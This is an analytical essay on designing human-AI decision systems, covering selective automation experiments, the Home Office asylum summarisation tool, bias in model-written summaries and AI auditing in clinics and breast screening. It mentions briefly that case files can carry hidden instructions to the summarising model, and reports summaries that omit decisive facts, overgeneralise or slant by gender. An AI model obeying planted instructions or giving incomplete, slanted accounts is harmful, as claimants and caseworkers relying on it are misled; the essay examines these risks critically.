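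Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. In the invented office, 100 of the 1,000 claims are ineligible, compared with 61 of the 110 that reach caseworkers. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 participants each sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Those who received mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind than those who received an even mix. The most likely explanation, which comes from an exploratory analysis, is that people expect variety and start to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. A caseworker who is used to refusing one claim in ten might likewise hesitate to refuse more than half.

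Deferral can also overload people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts as a queue, so the penalty for passing on another case is larger when the queue is long. In the paper's setting, the system also receives human answers only for the cases it passes on. The office likewise couldn't use caseworkers' decisions to check the model on the claims it kept, unless it also sent some of those claims to caseworkers.

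### Comparing people and automation at each score

An office that uses a model to score claims must decide which claims to pass to a caseworker and whether to show the caseworker the model's score. The working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) develops a way to make both choices from one set of measurements.

Participants judged whether statements were true or false. Let x be the model's calibrated estimate of the probability that a statement is true. An automated system answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its probability of being correct is max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see x. To maximize the number of correct answers, the system should decide whenever max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x), and people should decide the rest.

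If people used the score perfectly, V(x) would never be lower than max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the model. Automation improves accuracy in this framework only where people give the score too little weight.

The researchers measured V(x) in July 2024 with 1,501 US participants recruited online, who each judged 30 statements written from Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o produced the scores without internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at a further $20, and learned after each statement whether they were right.

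Grouping the scores into three bands shows the pattern:

| Scores in the band | Average score | People shown the average, predicted | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 0.24 | 73% right | 76% right |
| 0.40 to 0.68 | 0.57 | 64% right | 57% right |
| Above 0.68 | 0.81 | 79% right | 81% right |

People did seven points better than the model on cases where its confidence was low, and two or three points worse where its confidence was fairly high. When cases were compared by exact score, people did better between 0.33 and 0.69, so the best design automates every case outside that range.

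The measurements also show that people are more accurate when they see the exact scores of the statements they get, because V(x) is roughly U-shaped. Suppose the system gives people equal numbers of statements scored 0.24 and 0.81. They get about 76% right on average if they see those scores, but about 63% if they see only the overall average of about 0.53. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists did better with a coarse signal, but they had no useful information beyond the model's, while these participants could look things up.

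All this depends on the assumption that people's accuracy varies only with the probability they see, regardless of how the system calculated it. The researchers used this assumption to predict how well untested designs would work, then tested the predictions.

### Predictions and results

In September 2024, another 2,000 participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five designs. None of the designs used the model alone, because its accuracy can be calculated from its scores.

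| Design | Predicted from stage one | Result in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, with scores shown for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, with no individual scores shown | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the model | 67.3% | 68.9% |
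| Model decides everything | 73.3% | Not tested |

The three-level signal grouped scores into three bands and showed participants the average score for the band. They did about as well with it as with exact scores.

The predictions were off by at most 1.6 percentage points. The test was easier for the two automated designs, because participants judged only the statements left to them and the researchers calculated the accuracy of the rest from the calibrated scores. The largest error was for people working without the model, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also easier for people. The assumption about V(x) doesn't allow for this.

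Selective automation with scores was 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the same scores. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the model alone, so people's decisions improved accuracy. But showing people the scores for the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Once the model has decided the high-confidence cases, the scores people see are those near 0.5, which contain little information.

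Automation also saved time. People who saw scores and decided every statement themselves spent an average of 45 seconds per statement. If automated statements count as zero seconds, the average was 20 seconds with automation and scores, and 16 seconds with automation but no scores. An organisation that cared only about accuracy and staff time would choose automation without showing scores to its staff.

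Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a formula to the model's scores and the participants' own probability estimates, to see how accurate the two could be together. The formula was 75.3% accurate, hardly better than the 74.9% from simply dividing the statements between the model and the participants.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

In this experiment, participants gave the model's scores too little weight mostly because they trusted themselves too much, rather than because they distrusted the model. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the model's scores would raise it by 0.1 points.

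An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite among professional radiologists, who gave about the right weight to their own information but too little to the AI's. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, an office should find out which problem its staff have before training them, because telling overconfident caseworkers that the model is reliable would do little good.

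People also made less effort when the model's score indicated high confidence, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. Overall, showing scores reduced time spent and use of outside sources by only roughly a tenth. It had little effect on the quality of people's own information, except on statements the model scored as very likely false. A caseworker who skims files with extreme scores may be using her time sensibly, as long as those scores are reliable.

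### The same people with a stronger model

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues combined their old measurements with the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, for 5,000 of the statements. They didn't need to run a new experiment because V(x) describes people.

| Model | Model alone | People decide everything and see the score | Best selective automation | Share left to people |
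|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but this would be only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. Most of those statements have scores near the edge of the range where people do better, so people would beat the model only slightly. Letting people decide everything, even when they can see the model's scores, would now reduce accuracy by more than three points.

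Sol's real accuracy may be higher than 86.4%. The researchers checked 20 statements on which it disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. However, Sol might have inflated its score by finding the dataset online, although Sol's many errors make that less likely. The estimate also assumes that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's. If they had come to see the newer model as reliable, they might follow it more closely, which would make the design in which people decide every case more accurate.

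### How far the result applies

The participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement. Without the model, they got 68.9% right, while answering "true" every time would have scored about 65%. A professional fact-checker could do much better, which would raise V(x) and leave more statements to people. Private information would have the same effect. For example, a caseworker who can phone the cleaner can get evidence that even a better model would lack unless it could also contact her.

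The statements were politically neutral, came from an encyclopedia and had an official answer. Many public decisions have no such answer, and the people affected may change their behaviour once they learn how the model works. The researchers also counted both kinds of mistake equally. Their method can handle other goals, but the benefits office would have to measure the harm caused by human decisions at each score, using its own weights for the two mistakes. It could then leave a very different range of claims to caseworkers.

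Calibration is the hardest condition to meet outside an experiment. Agarwal and colleagues used about 42,000 statements with known answers to convert GPT-4o's raw scores into accurate probabilities. The benefits office knows the right answer only for claims that somebody investigated. If the benefit rules change and the model's high scores become too high, an automated system will keep refusing everyone above its threshold, including many more people who are eligible. People who trust their own judgement too much, a weakness in the experiment, would probably catch some of those mistakes.

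The experiment is good evidence that checking every output of an accurate, calibrated model can make results worse. It is much weaker evidence about caseworkers who have time and their own sources of information. An office could measure V(x) for its own staff before deciding.

### Human decisions at some cost in accuracy

Some people would want a person to decide the cleaner's claim even if a model made fewer mistakes. One reason is that the cleaner has an interest in being heard. She can give a caseworker an explanation that the system's designers didn't foresee, and the caseworker has to consider it and respond. A caseworker can also answer for the decision, but it may be hard to find anyone who will answer for a model's. Another concern is that a model repeats the same mistake in every similar case. If it doesn't process attached letters, every claimant whose explanation is in a letter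 loses, whereas one of twenty caseworkers might have read it.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that what people value can outweigh efficiency. They note that patients often appreciate human contact even where an AI system would diagnose them as well or better. But a patient may want a doctor to explain the diagnosis and offer support without wanting the doctor to make it. Their stronger argument is that people may catch rare and very harmful errors, but this is a reason to expect human involvement to improve results, so it doesn't justify accepting worse ones.

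The main reply is that mistakes also harm people. If the caseworkers in the invented example decided all 1,000 claims, they would wrongly refuse 45 eligible claimants a month, compared with three or four under the selective system. It would be difficult to tell the other 41 that they lost their benefits so that a person could decide. They might not have been meaningfully heard either. Deciding all 1,000 claims would take the caseworkers 167 hours. If they spent that time on 110 files instead, they would have an hour and a half for each, enough to find the sister's letter and phone the cleaner about it. If someone looks for uniform mistakes, they are also easier to find and correct than the scattered mistakes of twenty caseworkers.

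This reply is a strong argument against having people decide every claim, but a weaker one against a rule that only a person may refuse a claim. In the invented office, that rule would add the 20 claims scored 0.95 to the caseworkers' pile. They would have 130 files a month and more than an hour for each, and the expected harm would stay at 46 units. With a better model, the rule would increase the expected harm. At a score of 0.99, an automatic refusal has an expected harm of 0.04 units, compared with 0.2 if a caseworker decides. But nearly all of the extra harm would be wrong payments, which the office can bear more easily than a claimant can bear a wrong refusal. By contrast, if caseworkers decided the 870 low-scoring claims, they would wrongly refuse about 42 eligible people whom the model would have paid.

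Agarwal and colleagues analysed a similar arrangement, in which the system could automatically label statements true but never false. They predicted that people would get 65% of the remaining statements right if they adjusted for the higher share of false ones, and 61% if they didn't. An office that adopts the rule should therefore tell caseworkers roughly what share of the claims they receive are ineligible, which might also reduce the self-doubt that Pesenti and colleagues observed.

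The case for a human decision is also stronger when the decision itself is a form of power. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a society may want people to have the final say on which public statements are true. They estimate that having people decide every case using GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would lead to about 37 more mistakes per 1,000 statements than the best selective system. Those extra mistakes might be acceptable for disputed political claims, because letting one company's model settle what counts as true has dangers that accuracy doesn't measure. They are harder to justify for uncontroversial facts, such as the date of a football match.

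## Systems that summarise the evidence

Summarising seems to leave more of the decision to the caseworker than any of the other designs. The eight-line summary of the cleaner's claim contains no score or recommendation, and the caseworker keeps full formal authority to decide what to do next.

But the caseworker can only weigh the evidence she has seen. In the earlier calculation, the sister's letter lowered the probability that the cleaner is ineligible from 0.85 to about 0.36. If the summary leaves out the letter and the caseworker relies on it, her estimate stays at 0.85, and she applies the office's weights correctly and refuses the claim. When the letter is taken into account, refusing has an expected harm of about 2.6 units, compared with 0.36 for paying. A manager who checked only her reasoning would approve it, because it contains no mistake.

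The override rate is no help here either, because a summary contains no advice to override.

### How a true summary can mislead

A summary can steer a decision even when the file supports every line of it.

| Change | What the cleaner's file contains | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A letter that explains the deposit | Nothing about the letter |
| Emphasis | Two pages out of 40 about the deposit | Five lines out of eight about the deposit |
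| Order | The letter and the bank statement, with equal standing | The deposit in the first line, the letter in the last |
| Wording | A form that doesn't mention the deposit | "She failed to declare a deposit" |
| Lost uncertainty | A sister's statement that the money repaid a loan | "The deposit was a loan repayment" |

The last change favours the cleaner, but it is still a fault, because the caseworker can't judge how far to trust a sister's statement if the summary presents it as fact.

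Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the British digital rights group commissioned from barristers, cites research in which language models gave too much weight to the beginning and end of a text and struggled with the middle. It also cites evidence that the models miss subtext, which matters when someone describes a traumatic event indirectly. Files can also contain hidden instructions to the model.

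Invented details and omissions call for different checks. To find an invented detail, the caseworker looks in the file for support for each of the summary's eight lines. To find an omission, she needs a list of the facts that matter, which she can only make by reading the file. Researchers can measure the share of the summary's statements that the file supports and the share of the file's important facts that the summary includes. If the cleaner's file has ten important facts and the summary correctly reports all of them except the letter, it scores 100% on the first measure and 90% on the second, even though the letter is the fact that should change the outcome.

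### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation in deciding who receives asylum. The tool gives the caseworker a short summary of the asylum interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. A separate tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises information about conditions in the countries that applicants have fled.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of the summaries, run in two eight-week phases in 2024. The department chose two decision-making units that were available. The tool was used by 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 in each. Staff logged 334 cases in the test groups and 95 in the comparison groups.

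Caseworkers in the test group recorded their own review times, which were 23 minutes (32%) shorter per transcript on average. This implies a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase, and the department excluded the six replies it received after the second. Of the 26, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Ministers and campaigners have repeated this figure, but if it comes from the same survey, it represents six people.

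The department then reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its quality standard in both groups. It concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality, though it described the pilots as small and recommended a fuller evaluation.

That conclusion is weak, mainly because technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% they found to be inaccurate or incomplete. If one in five of those would have led to a wrong decision, the pilot's design prevented 18 wrong decisions per 1,000 summaries. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that a specialist had approved, and the 23 minutes don't include the specialist's time.

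The pilot was also too small to detect a moderate effect. If reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases and about half had met the standard, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points. They scored only some of the cases, so the real margin was wider.

Even the quality standard is doubtful. The Home Office measured quality with Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. Tuckett (2026), the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration, examined Calibre data in *An inspection of asylum casework*. His team calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, but the Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and the inspectors couldn't reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers rechecked the work of the specialists who assess decisions, they rated only 38% of it satisfactory.

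### The 2026 rollout

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible. An MP had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. He described no equivalent of the pilot's check on every summary. On the day the tool launched, the department was still working out how to monitor it. A week earlier, Norris had repeated the pilot's figures when asked about accuracy.

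Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's article *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first review. At a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% figure is about 11% to 20%, entirely above the pilot's 9%.

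The comparison isn't exact because the criteria changed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the department's description of its marking form. A summary fails if specialists judge that it isn't useful for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone doesn't make a summary fail. They might call a summary with a large gap "not useful", so the failure rate probably includes some omissions, but a readable, accurate summary that leaves out one decisive event could pass.

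Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the department for checking only 0.3% of summaries. The percentage is based on an estimate of about 70,000 cases handled in those months, because the department hasn't published the number of summaries. A random sample of 203 is enough for a rough error rate, whatever the total. The more serious problem is that the checks no longer protect individual claimants. In the pilot, specialists withdrew faulty summaries before anyone used them, but now they can check and withdraw at most a few hundred.

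Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth points out that voluntary channels attract too few reports to measure quality. Omissions are especially likely to go unreported, because caseworkers can't report a missing fact unless they have noticed it in the transcript.

Claimants are the people best able to notice a missing fact. They can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary, and the department doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI.

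There is also no clear evidence that the time saved in the pilot has sped up the system. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly average of initial decisions since April was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases may also have changed, so these figures don't show that the tool slowed decisions.

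### Is the tool lawful?

The barristers' opinion dates from March 2026, before the rollout. It starts from the rule that an asylum decision-maker must consider every fact that could bear on the claim. If a caseworker relies on a summary that omits such a fact, the decision may be unlawful. If the summary contains an error that affects the outcome, the decision may rest on a material mistake of fact.

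The barristers also conclude that fairness gives claimants a right to know that AI is part of the process and to see the summary, and that failing to tell them is "likely to be unlawful". They add that inaccurate summaries of personal data would breach data protection law. A campaign group instructed the barristers, who had only public information about the tool. A court could disagree with them, especially if the department produced evidence of safeguards that it hasn't published.

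The Home Office says trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to help navigate interview records and policy information. It told WIRED in October 2026 that the tools can't be used in isolation, that it monitors them regularly and that it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

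The disagreement is over whether caseworkers would still save the 23 minutes if they checked the summary against the transcript. Open Rights Group's barristers argue that carefully reading the whole transcript would leave hardly any time saved, so the department must in practice expect caseworkers to rely on summaries to some extent. The argument is good but not conclusive, because people can read a long document faster once they know what it is about. Caseworkers in the pilot also described the summary as a refresher, and in Tuckett's survey of July 2025, 73% of caseworkers said that their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same person generally conducts the interview and makes the decision. A caseworker who heard the claimant describe an arrest may remember it even if the summary leaves it out, but one who inherited the file from a colleague can't.

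The department could settle much of this with a planted-error test, in which users receive summaries that omit a known, decisive fact. In the pilot, it instead interviewed 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced them. People are poor judges of what influences them, and a reader who doesn't know that a fact was omitted can't tell whether the omission affected their decision.

Working conditions make reliance more likely. In the same survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. Only six of the 252 had used the summarising tool by then, so the survey provides little evidence about the tool itself, but it suggests that many caseworkers would welcome a reason to read less. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign briefing (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), adds that nobody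 requires caseworkers to check a summary against its source. This is consistent with the minister's rule that they must read all the evidence, since a caseworker could read a transcript without comparing it with the summary.

A refused claimant can usually appeal, but the judge may also be working from a summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence and produce timelines of events, but not for analysis. However, choosing which events belong in a timeline is itself a judgement about the case, and an appeal is less likely to catch omissions if the judge also starts from a summary.

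### Evidence of slant

Experiments that change one detail of a file and keep the rest the same provide the clearest evidence that summaries can be systematically slanted. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took real case notes for 617 older people receiving care from a London council, swapped the person's gender in each set, and had several models summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries.

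With Gemma, a Google model, the summaries of the men's versions emphasised health problems more and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often. In one pair of summaries, the man had a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the woman was independent despite her limitations. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, so an office can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. Rickman didn't test whether social workers would give the women less care, but councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that understates need could plausibly have that effect.

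An asylum department could run the same experiment by changing the nationality or gender in a set of transcripts. The Home Office pilot compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but it had too few cases to test every group. Changing the details avoids much of that problem, because it compares each transcript with an altered copy.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. A typical change is from "the treatment was effective in these patients" to "the treatment is effective". Model-written summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalisations. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation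 more likely, so an office can't rely on an instruction to "be accurate" without testing it.

GPT-4o, which Open Rights Group identifies as the model behind the asylum tool, was one of the models that often overgeneralised. But research papers are very different from interview transcripts, and newer models may do better. The equivalent error in an asylum summary would be to change "men I think were police" to "the police". This could help a claimant at first, but damage their credibility if the caseworker noticed that the summary didn't match the transcript.

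There is much less evidence on whether summaries change what readers decide. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had 70 people read either product reviews or model-written summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original review. The effect is large, but the purchases were hypothetical and the participants had no duty to read anything else.

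In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), sixteen health professionals reviewed a year of invented data on activity, sleep and blood pressure, with and without summaries beside the charts. The summaries gave them a quick overview that "anchored exploration", meaning it influenced where they looked next. In a later check, the averages in such summaries differed from the true values by about 4% on average, so a summary can guide attention even when its numbers are nearly right. The researchers didn't measure clinical decisions. None of these experiments shows how often a summary changes an official's decision about a real person, which is a serious gap because the Home Office already uses summaries at scale.

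### Remedies

Source links and extracts work better against invented details than against omissions, while fixed headings do more to reveal omissions.

| Remedy | Invented detail | Omitted letter | Reading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each line to its source | Easy to check | No line to check | Most |
| Use fixed headings | Little effect | Easier to notice if a heading covers it | Most |
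| Show extracts instead of new text | Unlikely | Still possible | Some |
| Read the file before the summary | Caught by a careful reader | Caught by a careful reader | Little |
| Compare a sample with the files | Frequency measured | Frequency measured | Most |
| Show the summary to the claimant | Claimant can correct it | Claimant can add it | Most, with some delay |

Links are the obvious improvement to the asylum tool, since its own users wanted them. They let a caseworker check the wording and certainty of a line as well as its truth. To help caseworkers spot omissions, the software would also need to list the documents that no line draws on. The cleaner's caseworker would then see "letter from sister, page 31" among the unused documents. She might still overlook it if the file also had 25 unused pages of bank terms and duplicate forms, so the list needs short descriptions as well as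 page numbers.

Fixed headings can make omissions easier to notice. If every summary must have a heading for the claimant's explanations, a model that misses a letter of explanation has to write "none found" there, and a caseworker who spoke to the claimant last week may realise that this is false. However, headings cover only what their designer expected, and asylum claims often depend on unusual facts.

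Extracts preserve the original wording, including phrases like "I think" and "my sister says", so they suit testimony and other evidence where exact words matter. But the model still selects and orders the passages, and a quotation out of context can mislead as badly as a paraphrase. Extracts are also longer than paraphrases, so they save less time.

Reading the file first is the only remedy on the list that gives the caseworker an independent view of every case, but it also removes most of the reason for buying the system. Reading first makes more sense when weeks pass before the decision, because the summary can then remind the caseworker of evidence she has already seen. An office could also require it only for refusals, where a missing explanation does the most harm.

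Sampling shows whether the office has a problem with its summaries, but it doesn't fix those outside the sample. The reviewer should read the file and list the important facts before seeing the summary, because reading the summary first may anchor the reviewer too. Even if a reviewer finds no serious omissions in 100 randomly chosen files, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30 claims a month in the benefits office.

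Open Rights Group's barristers want claimants to see the summary before the decision, which is probably the best protection against omissions. The cleaner could quickly notice, without training, that eight lines about her deposit don't mention the loan. Asylum claimants may need a translation and a lawyer, which costs money and adds days. But the department already lets them correct the interview record, so it could send the summary with it.

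## Auditing by models and of models

In an audit, either a model checks people's decisions or people check a model's decisions.

When a model audits human decisions, people have more room for independent judgement than under any other design. A caseworker decides without seeing a score, recommendation or summary, and she sees the model's output only when it finds a problem. But she still does all the work of deciding, so the reason to buy the system is to reduce mistakes rather than to save staff time.

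### Why independence matters

Suppose 1,000 files each contain a problem that a careful reader could find, and that the caseworker and the model each miss 10% of them. The caseworker misses 100. How many both miss depends on how the model does on those 100:

share missed by both = share the caseworker misses × share of those that the model also misses.

Suppose a first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 problems, and a model that checks the same cases also misses 10% of the 1,000. If the misses are independent, the model misses 10 of the reviewer's 100, so 1% of all problems get past both. If the two miss the same problems, the model misses all 100, and the check adds nothing. If the model misses 40 of the 100, 4% get past both. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 10% miss rate in all three cases.

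A caseworker and a model can miss the same thing for ordinary reasons. The letter on page 31 may be a bad scan that neither can read. A model trained on past caseworkers' decisions may have learned to overlook what they overlooked, and some files are hard for anyone.

Breast screening offers a way to measure this, because many programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm that tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Doctors diagnosed 269 cancers after at least one of the three readers had flagged the mammogram. One radiologist and the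 AI together had flagged 261 of them, two radiologists 250, and the AI alone 246. The AI caught 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, but missed 23 that at least one of them had caught.

That is good evidence that many misses don't coincide, but the design can't count the ones that do, because nobody investigated a mammogram further if all three readers passed it. Some of the cancers missed this way appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares how one AI model scored interval cancers and cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The newest version gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers but only 44.5% of the interval cancers. If the model and the radiologists missed cancers independently, the two figures would be about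 the same. Part of the gap comes from tumours that weren't yet visible, which no check could have found. The previous version gave the top score to 87.1% and 45.0% respectively, so the upgrade helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest test of a language model as an auditor took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In an early version of the tool, AI Consult, they had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The current version runs in the background. Each time a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, GPT-4o checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is feedback the clinician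 can choose to open. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but does not have to act on.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda assigned the clinicians at random, and physicians who knew nothing about the tool graded the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

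The graders saw only the notes, and better notes can make the same care look better. When two graders reviewed the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Patients' reports didn't clearly differ between the groups. Among those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of patient outcomes, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly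 across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

The trial didn't rule out a benefit either. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and their estimate of the effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can change few outcomes. The expert panel again preferred the AI group's notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans in them. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of what the panel liked may have been the model's text.

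Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who says she would have sent a sick child home without AI Consult, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Cases like this are the reason to have such a tool, but a trial with about 200 treatment failures in total could easily miss them.

### Too many alerts

When mistakes are rare, most alerts are usually wrong, and people stop reading them. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers decide 1,000 claims and get 50 wrong. A model that flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones sends back 45 + 95 = 140 files, and about a third of its flags are correct. If the caseworkers improve and get only 10 wrong, the same model sends back 9 + 99 = 108 files, and only 8% of its flags are correct. If the office raises the model's threshold so that it flags 60% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones, then with the original 50 mistakes it sends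 back about 40 files, and three-quarters of its flags are correct. The model finds 15 fewer mistakes, but the caseworkers are more likely to read what it sends.

At Penda, early red alerts kept appearing because clinicians hadn't recorded a full history. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda loosened the threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Timing was also a problem when the check ran only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, because the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

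Even after these changes, clinicians ignored a lot of good advice. In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28% of cases. The clinicians had no extra incentive to follow the alerts.

In the earlier study, Penda had put some pressure on clinicians by measuring how many of each one's visits ended with a red alert unresolved, telling them how they ranked against their peers, and offering coaching. The share of such visits fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group, where the model ran without showing its results. The reduction in errors was also larger after this campaign began. But the ranking measures agreement with the model, so a clinician can improve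 her rank by giving in to a bad alert. Penda's alerts were good enough to make this a reasonable risk, but an office that did the same with a weaker model would be training its staff to defer to it.

### Careless first decisions

A caseworker who knows that a model will check her work may take less care, leaving the office with one check when it thinks it has two. Penda's data suggest the opposite. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that were less likely to get a red response. The study lasted only eleven weeks, which is a short time for carelessness to develop.

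Clinicians did come to wait for the check. The first version displayed nothing when the model had no concerns, and clinicians paused in case an alert was coming, so Penda added a green tick to let them carry on. Green was not a reliable sign of a correct decision, although a tick is easy to read as approval. The graders found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where the model's final rating of the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 34% of visits where the treatment was rated green. The rates were much higher after a final red, at 46% and 68%. The colour did not predict errors in the choice of tests, which occurred at a rate of about 30% whatever the rating.

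An office can look for carelessness by copying Penda's hidden mode, in which the model checks decisions but staff don't see the results. If caseworkers who expect a check make more mistakes in their first decisions than caseworkers in the hidden group, the audit is weakening their judgement.

### Safety nets in breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The study included an audit with far fewer alerts. A radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing which areas, if any, the AI had marked as suspicious. If she judged the mammogram normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted her to look again.

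Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, or 0.9%. They accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, and 12% of all the cancers found in the group. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

The same software also worked against independence by tagging 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal in the radiologist's list before she opened them. She spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on an untagged one. Tagged images are probably easier, so the difference doesn't prove carelessness, but she opened them already expecting a normal result.

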